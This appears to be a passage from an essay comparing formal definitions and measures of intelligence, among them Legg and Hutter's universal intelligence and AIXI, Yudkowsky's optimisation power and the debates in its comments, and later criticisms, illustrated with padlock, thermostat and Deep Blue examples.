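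Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the learning requirement. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones, such that a chosen set of judges cannot tell the new examples from the originals, within some tolerance. A model that consistently answers a certain kind of problem correctly is still intelligent in that domain with frozen parameters and no randomness. Learning is a change in how well a system performs, so Ng treats Chollet's learning efficiency as a separate dimension, on which a highly intelligent system may do badly.

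A model with frozen parameters can still use examples in its prompt, which weakens Ng's example. His general point still holds, because a system can perform well without improving. But trivial systems then count as intelligent again. Ng explicitly accepts systems that rely on memorisation or exhaustive listing, so Block's table would qualify. He also treats a classifier's input and verdict together as something it generates, so a padlock that gives the right verdict on every code would count as perfectly intelligent about codes.

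*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) takes a middle position, defining intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. A large random table does not qualify just for having many states. The structure may be learned or evolved, so inherited abilities that Wang would dismiss as instinct can contribute. The definition fits the engineer and the frozen model, since both rely mostly on what they acquired earlier. But it still requires the capacity to acquire structure, and it does not settle whether a few minutes of learning are enough.

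### A stage between narrow and general AI

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, treats adaptation as a stage between today's narrow systems and general intelligence. It is a matter of degree and relative to a given range of tasks. A system has this kind of intelligence to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It performs about as well as systems that people have tuned for each task.
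2. The settings that people choose for it do not depend on the task.
3. It reconfigures itself according to what it infers about the task.

These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how strongly a network responds to each error. Kriuk thinks progress should mean fewer hyperparameters and says no current system has eliminated them all. His adaptivity index is (1 − h/m) × r, where h is the number of settings people must choose for each task, m is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and r is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's.

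The learning thermostat scores very high on this index. If a hand-tuned controller needs four settings for each house, and the thermostat needs none and performs 95% as well, its index is 0.95 out of a possible 1. This is consistent with Kriuk's view that a system can be adaptive but narrow. His example is a program that chooses its own step size and methods for solving one family of equations and can do nothing else. His shorter definition requires a "diverse" range of tasks, but the index does not measure diversity, so it does not distinguish a clever machine from a well-designed heating control.

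Without Kriuk's third condition, a very large model with fixed weights could qualify if it had learned every task in training. He calls such a model pretrained rather than adaptive. He counts learning from examples in a prompt as reconfiguration, so a language model can meet the condition even though its weights are fixed. Yet he also calls language models mostly narrow because, he argues, the person who writes the prompt does the adapting.

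These two judgments conflict unless the kind of prompt matters. Someone who explains a new job once, in terms a colleague would also need, has only set the task and left the rest to the model, whereas someone who tries twenty wordings until one works has searched and judged the results on the model's behalf. Kriuk treats choosing a prompt template as choosing a setting, which fits trying twenty wordings much better than explaining the job once.

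## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments, from 2005

Wang and Chollet both define intelligence by how a system improves. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead define it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They judge the agent by its results, whether or not those results come from learning. An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with.

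Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached this definition by comparing ten others, mostly from psychologists. They found three common features: someone deals with an outside situation, can succeed or fail in it, and doesn't fully know it in advance. Their list begins with Binet's sentence about judgment, quoted in full, but their own definition doesn't mention judgment. They regard abilities such as reasoning and planning as means, and intelligence as the effect of having them. On this view, judgment matters only as far as it helps an agent reach its goals.

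### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number that tells the agent how good its situation is.
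- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
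- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

In one example, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the prize is the reward. Suppose the prize is 50 cents in the first round and halves every round, so a player who always wins collects a dollar in total. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, so V = 0.5. Guessing at random among 0, 1 and 2 gives V = 0.33. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, guessing two heads would win 81% of the rounds, and a good player would soon notice and switch. Learning raises the score, and learning early raises it most because the first prizes are the largest.

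There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test may ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

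### Three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One agent is fairly good everywhere, and two others are each perfect in one environment and useless in the rest.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist | Specialist in A | Specialist in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
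| C | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total score | | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The generalist easily beats the specialist in C but loses to the specialist in A. It would need to score more than 0.57 in every environment to come first. If we choose a reference machine on which C takes one bit and A takes three, the specialists swap scores, even though no agent behaves differently.

The definition therefore requires success in a "wide range" of environments only if the weight is spread widely among them. If every environment took at least 20 bits to describe, none could have a weight above about one millionth, and a specialist in just one would score almost nothing. The weights would still have to shrink towards zero as environments get more complex. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) points out that a finite number of environments always determines all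 but a tiny part of the score. He adds that a few lucky actions early in a simple environment can count for more than good decisions in a very difficult one.

### From random agents to AIXI

Legg and Hutter could not calculate any scores, but they argued for a ranking of some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It collects some reward because certain environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue plays superb chess but also scores very low, because it can do nothing else and the rules of chess are complex enough that the game has a small weight.

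They place a very simple learner above Deep Blue. The learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward followed. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It can pick up simple regularities in many environments, although most people would find Deep Blue far more impressive.

It fails in a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it ignores its last action. A version that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate. Both versions also consider only the next reward, which is a mistake in a game about a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a larger one. Resting for the first two rounds gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding gives 1/4. A learner that plans two rewards ahead will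 climb, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher still. They don't know where people belong in the ranking, since the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

Chollet's formula gives a padlock a score of zero, but on this scale even a stone, treated as an agent that always does nothing, gets a positive score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1, because one possible environment always gives the maximum reward and another never gives any. The scale is less useful for comparing trivial systems with each other. An agent that always presses the same button may score higher or lower than one that presses buttons at random, depending on which buttons the heavily weighted environments reward.

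At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. Consider every program that could describe the environment, and discard those that conflict with what has happened so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight that halves with every bit of its length.
3. For each possible action, work out the future rewards under each program, assuming the best choices afterwards.
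4. Average these rewards using the weights, and take the action with the highest average.

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one is four times as probable, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. According to the shorter program, the left lever gives a reward of 0.6 and the right one gives nothing. According to the longer one, the left lever gives nothing and the right one gives a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the left lever and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left. If it receives nothing, it discards the shorter program and pulls the right lever next time.

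AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still treats this "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### Who decides what is good

In this scheme the environment supplies the reward, so the agent has to predict which actions will lead to reward but never has to judge what is good. Newell and Simon made a similar division when they put the test of a solution in the problem and left the solver to estimate which steps were promising. AIXI is an evaluator in the sense that it estimates a score for every action and takes the best. But it gets its scores by running through possible environments and futures, much as a chess program with unlimited time could find the value of a position by following every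 line of play to the end.

The score also depends on what the agent does with its estimates. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that predicts equally well but always takes the action with the lowest expected reward, and so gets the lowest possible score. If evaluating were enough for intelligence, the twin would be as intelligent as AIXI, so the strong form of the evaluation thesis conflicts with this measure. A defender can reply that the twin has a different goal and pursues it perfectly. If we replace each reward r with 1 − r, the twin gets the highest score and AIXI the lowest. But the defender then has to judge the twin by a standard of its own, which the measure doesn't allow.

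Legg and Hutter concede that the real universe contains no rewards for particular agents. People interpret events as good or bad internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They say a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They don't give the agent complete control of its own reward, because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

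*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how AIXI can work without external rewards. The environment produces only observations, and a utility function assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations. This puts the standard inside the agent, but someone else still has to decide which histories are good before AIXI can pursue them.

### A measure that nobody can compute

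Like Chollet's formula, this one depends on the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate K or the score. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) acknowledges that AIXI is more a theory than an algorithm, because a program can approach AIXI's choices only in the limit.

Legg and Hutter reply that theirs is a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, but we can check only for some kinds of regularity. If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. Practical tests can sample environments and use a measure of complexity that takes running time into account.

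This is a good defence of an uncomputable definition, and also explains why Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests test is unsatisfactory. But we can only rank real systems by arguments like the one about Deep Blue, which become harder to make as systems become more complicated.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. A short translation program limits the difference, because adding it lets the second machine run any program written for the first. If the translator is 10 bits long, switching to the second machine can raise an environment's complexity by at most 10 bits. A 10-bit rise changes the environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which could easily reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as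 the machine was simple.

Hibbard showed that without some restriction on the machine, an agent's score can depend almost entirely on one environment, a more extreme version of the toy case. For any environment, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes that environment and every other usable program starts with eleven zeros. The chosen environment then has half of the maximum possible weight, and all the others together have less than 0.001.

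Leike and Hutter later showed that the same problem affects AIXI, which also needs a reference machine to weight the possible environments. They chose a machine that makes AIXI almost certain that it will never receive any reward again if it departs from some fixed way of behaving. AIXI then follows that behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from it. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that its belief is false. For example, if the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the fixed behaviour gets only every third one right, AIXI will continue to score 1/3, even though guessing at random would score 1/2.

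They conclude that an AIXI with a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum on the measure, and that on a suitable machine any computable behaviour can score close to the maximum. Their example is "do nothing", and a padlock's behaviour would qualify too. They call the measure "entirely subjective" and regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad choice of machine can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

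Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could accept only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The limit on length would also have to be strict, because a translator of about 10 bits in one direction is enough to make AIXI follow the fixed behaviour whenever it expects more than 0.001 from it. The translator in the other direction has to describe that behaviour, but the description can be very short if the behaviour is to do nothing.

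These results don't show that every ranking is arbitrary. On almost any sensible machine, the learner that remembers two rounds should beat one that acts at random. But the formula alone doesn't establish that ranking, because we also have to judge which machines are sensible.

### Why simplicity should count

Even with a natural machine, we could question the preference for simple environments. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across many environments. But they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and point out that the universe contains both simplicity and complexity. Hibbard objects that Occam's razor favours short answers, while the programs in the formula are questions. A longer program is usually a harder question and arguably deserves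 more weight.

Legg and Hutter had already distinguished complexity from difficulty. A complex environment, one that takes a very long program to describe, can still be easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity because they want agents to score well for making reasonable guesses. In one example, a man puts twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. If saying yes has earned each of the first twelve notes, yes is the intelligent answer for the thirteenth, even if the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one.

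Hibbard also showed that weighting all environments equally would not work. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent's score is exactly the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a padlock, Deep Blue and a human would each score 0.5, because an agent could learn nothing about the future from the past. So a useful measure has to favour environments with patterns that an agent can learn. The result doesn't justify halving the weight for every bit. Hibbard preferred to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and maximum length, so that they would be more like the physical world.

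Any such weighting also assumes that success in one environment can make up for failure in another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this as a substantive assumption, which someone who believes in several distinct kinds of intelligence doesn't have to accept.

### Environments built to defeat an agent

For any agent, we can design an environment in which it fails. Hibbard describes one based on a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. It gives AIXI no reward at any of those steps and gives another agent the full reward. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that for any agent, however simple, no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, because we can always construct an environment that rewards the first agent and punishes the other. Comparing agents environment by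 environment therefore cannot show that AIXI is better than a simple agent such as a padlock.

The weights provide a partial answer. An environment that gives no reward after "left" and the maximum reward after "right" defeats an agent that starts with "left". The reverse environment is about equally simple, so on a machine that favours neither, the two roughly cancel out. The score then depends on environments in which the agent can learn something before it has to commit to a choice.

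A more practical version of the objection concerns the environment we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system starts with far more knowledge of roads. AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving. This is a reason to distinguish intelligence from usefulness, but it also suggests that people who call a driver intelligent are thinking of far fewer environments than the formula covers.

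### Leaving out the cost of computing

The score does not depend on how much computation an agent uses, although Wang makes limited resources part of his definition. Legg and Hutter argue that this condition is unnecessary if every possible system has limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, the condition would be wrong, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a smaller brain would not make a rat more intelligent than a person if both could learn and solve problems equally well. They value efficiency, but as a separate goal for AI research.

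They therefore accept Block's lookup table. If a machine does well in a wide range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table. Leike and Hutter show how well a table could do. Suppose each reward counts 95% as much as the one before. The first 90 steps then determine all but 1% of the total, so a table that copies AIXI's choices for those steps scores within 0.01 of the maximum. If the environment can send only two different signals at each step, the table needs about 10²⁷ entries. Building it would also require knowing AIXI's choices, which no program can calculate in general.

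Such a table compares its record of past events with its entries and never estimates whether an action is good. Anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition must therefore give up even the weak form of the evaluation thesis as a claim about every possible system. They can still hold that any machine we could build would have to evaluate in order to score highly.

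## Intelligence as optimisation power, from 2008

Legg and Hutter score an agent on its results in every environment that a program can describe. Yudkowsky proposed a figure for a single result. In the blog post *Optimization*, from September 2008, he measured how small a target a process hits, compared with everything that could have happened. He developed the idea that October in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs an order of preference among the possible outcomes and a way to count them:

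1. List the possible outcomes and rank them by preference.
2. Count those that rank at least as high as the outcome reached.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well.
4. Turn the fraction upside down and take its logarithm to base 2.

If there are N outcomes and n of them are at least as good as the one reached, the optimisation power is log₂(N/n) bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so 20 bits means reaching an outcome in about the top millionth. In an example from the comments on the October post, a puzzle has eight possible states. One is best, one is second best and the other six tie for last. A robot scores log₂(8/1) = 3 bits for reaching the best state, log₂(8/2) = 2 bits for the second best and log₂(8/8) = 0 bits for any of the other six.

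The padlock has 10,000 settings and only one opens it, so opening it scores log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. On Ashby's measure, the lock earned this score for singling out the code, but on Yudkowsky's, whoever opens the lock earns it. A thief scores 13.3 bits whether he tries every code or infers the right one from what he knows about the owner.

A child who opens the lock with one lucky turn also scores 13.3 bits. Averaging over many attempts corrects for luck, because a random setting scores 13.3 bits once in 10,000 attempts and zero otherwise, an average of about 0.001 bits. The comment with the eight-state puzzle also recommends this kind of average because, without it, a robot that solves the same puzzle twice would count as twice as powerful.

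The score also depends on which outcomes we count. If we count only the 100 codes that begin with 19, opening the lock scores 6.6 bits, and if we count just two outcomes, open and shut, it scores one bit. Yudkowsky's baseline is what would probably happen if nothing were optimising. He adds that people tend to use their own ability as the baseline, so they give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them but that a chimpanzee would struggle to find. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the blogger mattmacdermott (2023) asks whether optimisation could be measured on a consistent scale, as information has been since Shannon defined it in bits. The padlock example suggests that it could, but only after people agree on a baseline.

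### Whose preferences

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic problem in the comments on *Optimization* (2008). Unless we restrict the preferences a system might have, we can explain any behaviour as optimising something. For example, thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would count as having exerted 30 bits of optimisation power.

Yudkowsky replied that attributing preferences to a system must help us predict what happens, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Describing the system's goal and power should shorten the message needed to describe what it does. Saying that a mind wanted one particular sequence of thirty coin flips takes as many bits as giving the sequence, so it doesn't shorten the description. We don't need a goal to describe a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands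 heads" is simpler. A goal does help us describe Deep Blue, because we can predict that it will win much more easily than we can predict its moves. Dennett's intentional stance also explains a system by its goals, and Yudkowsky adds a way to measure how much this shortens the description.

### Adding efficiency and breadth

Trying every code takes far longer than inferring the right one, but the optimisation power is the same. Tim Tyler, another commenter, objected that if we ignore the number of trials, the time and the resources, the best method is usually exhaustive search.

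Yudkowsky had already proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, defining intelligence as "efficient optimization". This is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, even though engineers still cannot build a butterfly. Evolution needed millions of species and billions of years, and engineers are catching up using far fewer resources.

A comment in *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion, replies that the original figure already accounts for the resources a system uses, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. This is true only when there is a deadline. Suppose the code begins with 19 and a thief has forty seconds to try codes, at one per second. He has a 0.4% chance of opening the lock if he chooses codes at random without repeating any, and a 40% chance if he tries only codes that begin with 19. Given three hours, he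 will open the lock either way, so the figure is the same for both methods.

Measuring optimisation power in bits per second would put time back into the measure. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 discussion of the October post, suggested this but then objected that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

A fast calculator and Deep Blue are also narrow, so Yudkowsky requires breadth. In his example, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Toby, another commenter, asked which domains count, since no system can do well in all possible ones. Legg and Hutter answer a similar question by weighting environments, but Yudkowsky gives no such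 rule.

Breadth and efficiency also help distinguish intelligence from power. Hanson raised this issue by pointing out that wealth, too, lets people achieve unlikely goals. One commenter imagines that somebody tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world far more effectively than Einstein, but he is no more intelligent. Yudkowsky can reply that the password is a resource, and that the idiot would achieve little in most other situations.

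### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg argued that the size of a target isn't enough to determine how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the ground slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if there is no slope to follow or the slopes are misleading.

Toby gave an example of two tasks that each require a program to output ten million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two sequences qualify, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so producing either scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the bits must form a pleasant song in MP3 format. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than alternating 0 and 1.

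Yudkowsky replied that the alternating task looks easy because people immediately think of a short program for it. Someone who could only submit random sequences and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. He concluded that "impressiveness" is more complicated than optimisation power and should build on it. Another commenter answered that the problem changes if the tester returns only "good" or "bad", and that alternating would be easy again if the tester also reported how close each attempt came.

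This is the difference Ashby described between testing whole answers and settling one component at a time. Yudkowsky's figure doesn't reflect that difference, because the padlock is a 13.3-bit target whether or not it gives clues about wrong codes.

Optimisation power measures how unlikely an outcome was, not how much it matters or how much work went into it, so an enormous feat can also score very low. A commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is really gone. The AI's optimisation power is still only about one bit. Yudkowsky's own example is a switch that decides whether the world survives, which also takes only one bit to set.

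### Hanson's production function

Hanson also thought it made little sense to divide by the resources used. Economists would use a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features, such as computing time, memory and design. It shows how much the output rises when one input rises and the others stay the same. Hanson admitted that grouping very different tasks and inputs would be hard, and that someone would still have to decide which inputs count as the system's intelligence.

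Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that simply dividing bits of optimisation by operations is naive. Suppose mind A achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and mind B achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but B is probably much better designed.

Random search shows why. It takes about a trillion tries on average to hit a 40-bit target, so if each try takes one operation, A does no better than chance. An 80-bit target takes more than 10²⁴ tries, so B does about 600 billion times better than chance. Doubling the resources of a random search adds only one bit, but B has 40 more bits than A.

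But Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would solve the problem. They also divide a small change in output by a small change in input. They need a value for each input and output, but an AI may produce a hypothesis or a design, which has no natural unit. Counting copies wouldn't help, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Economists can use market prices, but those depend on valuations that traders have already made.

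He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This ranks the thief who infers the code above the thief who tries every code. But it cannot rank two systems if each does better on different tasks, and it doesn't measure how much more intelligent one system is than another, so it can't support the claim that a padlock is slightly intelligent.

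Even the original figure is hard to calculate outside small, formal problems. Yudkowsky compares it to perfect probabilistic reasoning, an ideal that practical methods can only approximate.

### Does a solved game need optimisation?

Yudkowsky remarked that chess might seem pointless to a mind far beyond ours, because a simple program like Deep Blue can deal with it. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* took up this remark and argued that playing checkers (draughts) needs no optimisation power, since a program can now do it as mechanically as water runs downhill. In April 2007, a program had completed an 18-year proof that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the commenter based the argument on this.

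Others disagreed. One wrote that producing a solution can require optimisation even when the solution is known. Another called the checkers program the most powerful possible optimiser for checkers from the standard opening position, though perhaps not the most efficient.

They are right about the number of bits, which depends only on the outcome. Deep Blue is just as mechanical as the checkers program, so being mechanical can't be what matters. But the proof did change when the work is done. It took 18 years, and a program that uses its results has much less to work out in each game. Yudkowsky similarly observes that Deep Blue's programmers only had to build it once, although the machine has to optimise each game separately.

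According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, considered the checkers program comparatively dumb because it checks outcomes one by one, whereas the best chess programs also use rules of thumb derived from human play. Yudkowsky had once judged Deep Blue by its method too. In *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, a 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that brute force had crushed Kasparov and that nobody could compare the machine's feat to cognition. By his later measure, the win counts in full whatever method produced it, and brute force only reduces the efficiency.

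### Deep Blue with nobody to move its pieces

*Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes how a person saw the board and moved the pieces for Deep Blue during the 1997 match. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if that person went away, or if it no longer displayed its moves in a form that people could understand. The commenter regarded intelligence as something inside the mind, and behaviour and results as excellent evidence of it but not part of its definition.

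Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone would distinguish Deep Blue's intelligence from that of a "heavy inert metal box" if Deep Blue had no way to act. Someone else joked that a tree near their home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

A commenter called Nominull had raised a version of this objection with Yudkowsky in September, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses power, not intelligence, because intelligence is how efficiently he uses the resources he has, including his limbs. This answer works for the man because he can still speak. But a system with no outputs achieves nothing, so its intelligence by this measure is zero whatever its resources.

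The question about the metal box concerns evidence of intelligence, and something could be intelligent without anyone being able to tell. In this case an engineer could tell, by connecting a probe to Deep Blue's memory and reading the move it had chosen, while the same probe would find no moves in a tree.

The probe does give Deep Blue an output, as Yudkowsky could object, but it takes no part in choosing the move. Picking the best of thirty legal moves is a selection of 4.9 bits, all of it made by Deep Blue. The game would go the same way if someone else moved the pieces, but not if a weaker program chose the moves. It therefore makes more sense to call a system intelligent if it would steer events well once connected, as Deep Blue would and the tree would not.

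According to the evaluation thesis, unplugging Deep Blue's display doesn't affect its intelligence, because Deep Blue still judges positions just as well. But its optimisation power over the board falls to zero.

How much someone could achieve by acting on an evaluator's verdicts depends on the number of options. If Deep Blue only scored positions and never named a move, a person could still play well by having it score the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best score. This method wouldn't work for writing a 100-character text, even with a perfect judge, because there are far too many possible texts to try.

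The commenter who asked about Deep Blue also imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly ideal course of action. The machine has no goals of its own and doesn't steer anything, but the commenter would call it intelligent because it solves problems. Tyler also thought optimisation power should measure the ability to solve optimisation problems, and called the solutions' effect on the world a side issue. But both the advising machine and Tyler's problem solver have to find a solution as well as judge it, so these objections don't support the strong form of the evaluation thesis.

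Yudkowsky's more recent wording makes evaluation one part of optimisation. A reference entry also called *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, describes an optimisation process as one that searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit improbable targets. An agent predicts outcomes and chooses according to how it ranks them. The ranking is evaluation, but the agent also has to find the plans, predict their results and carry one out. This account fits the weak form of the thesis and perhaps the moderate one.

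### Bottle caps and livers

A definition based on results also has trivial cases. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan discussed two of them to criticise the idea that a system optimises something if that thing reaches a much higher value than it would without the system. One is a bottle cap, which would count as an optimiser because it keeps in water that would otherwise eventually spill or evaporate.

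By a simple count, the cap's score is enormous. Suppose the bottle holds one litre and stands in a room of 30,000 litres, and each molecule of water could be anywhere in the room. The chance that a given molecule is in the bottle is one in 30,000, or 14.9 bits. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores about 5 × 10²⁶ bits for keeping them all in the bottle.

Filan accepted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because it is simpler to describe it as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something with a goal. He therefore gave another example, his own liver, which is too complicated to describe so briefly. Without it he would die and earn no more money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if his liver did something else. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

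Alex Flint offered a different criterion in *The Ground of Optimization* (2020). An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and it keeps doing so if something disturbs it along the way. The capped bottle fails this test because the cap doesn't bring the water back if someone pours out a glass. The liver also fails as an optimiser of Filan's bank balance, because it does nothing to refill the account if a thief empties it.

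A thermostat in a heated room passes, since the room returns to 19 degrees after someone opens a window and closes it again. The padlock alone fails because it stays at whatever code someone leaves it on. If it has a motor that turns the wheels until the lock opens, the combined system passes. Ashby's homeostat, which tried new settings whenever something pushed its needles away from the centre, also passes.

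A ball in a valley also meets Flint's definition of optimisation, as he accepts, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. This doesn't refute him, since he wasn't defining intelligence. But it does show that optimisation in his sense needs no evaluator, because nothing in the ball compares one position with another. The ball isn't intelligent, and neither is the padlock, which evaluates without optimising, so neither optimising nor evaluating is enough on its own for intelligence.

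Flint also considered how easily someone can give a system a new target. Someone can change a thermostat's target by turning a dial, but would need a new valley to change the ball's. The thermostat therefore ranks above the ball, but far below the thief, who can choose a different lock for himself.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimisation" for two kinds of process. In selection, a system can try many options, see how good each one is and keep the best. Examples are a thief trying codes and a program searching for the shortest route on a map. In control, a system acts as events unfold and cannot go back to try an alternative. Demski's examples include a guided missile, and a thermostat works the same way.

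Yudkowsky's measure suits selection better, because the options exist and can be counted. To apply it to a thermostat, somebody has to imagine what the room would have been like on the same night with a different or random device. The number of bits depends on which alternatives they imagine.

Selection and control can also require different evaluators. Selection needs something that can score the options, whereas a controller may need only a signal for which way to correct its course. Many systems combine the two. Deep Blue selects when it compares lines of play in its memory, where it can abandon a bad line without affecting its position in the game. It acts as a controller when it plays a move, because it can't take the move back.

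### Comparing a search with blind chance

*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), by Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin, proposes a more recent measure based on the effort a search requires. It builds on Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as search and applies it to living things without brains. The measure is the effort a random search would need divided by the effort the organism's own search needs, expressed as a base-10 logarithm. If an amoeba moving at random would take 10,000 steps to reach food, and it gets there in 100 by following a chemical trail, it scores 2.

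One of their cases is a flatworm that loses its head in water containing barium, then grows a new head that tolerates the barium. Its cells have to adjust the activity of the right genes out of many thousands, and they could hardly find the right ones by trying combinations at random.

The same formula can score ways of opening the padlock. The table counts each try as one unit of resources and compares the scores with Yudkowsky's measure.

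| Method | Average tries | Optimisation power in bits | Saving over blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes, with repeats | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Counting up from 0000 | 5,000 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| Trying only codes that begin with 19, when the code is one of them | 50 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Feeling when each wheel is right | 22 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Using a code overheard from the owner | 1 | 13.3 | 4 |

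Optimisation power is the same in every row, since the lock ends up open each time. Chis-Ciure and Levin's ratio separates blind search from inference, which Yudkowsky could do only by adding efficiency to his definition. But the thief who overheard the code scores highest, though he needed no more intelligence than the village idiot with the password. The ratio doesn't distinguish working something out from already knowing it, a difference Chollet's formula is meant to capture by counting prior knowledge. The ratio also covers only one problem at a time, so it doesn't measure breadth, and the score depends on what is counted as a cost.

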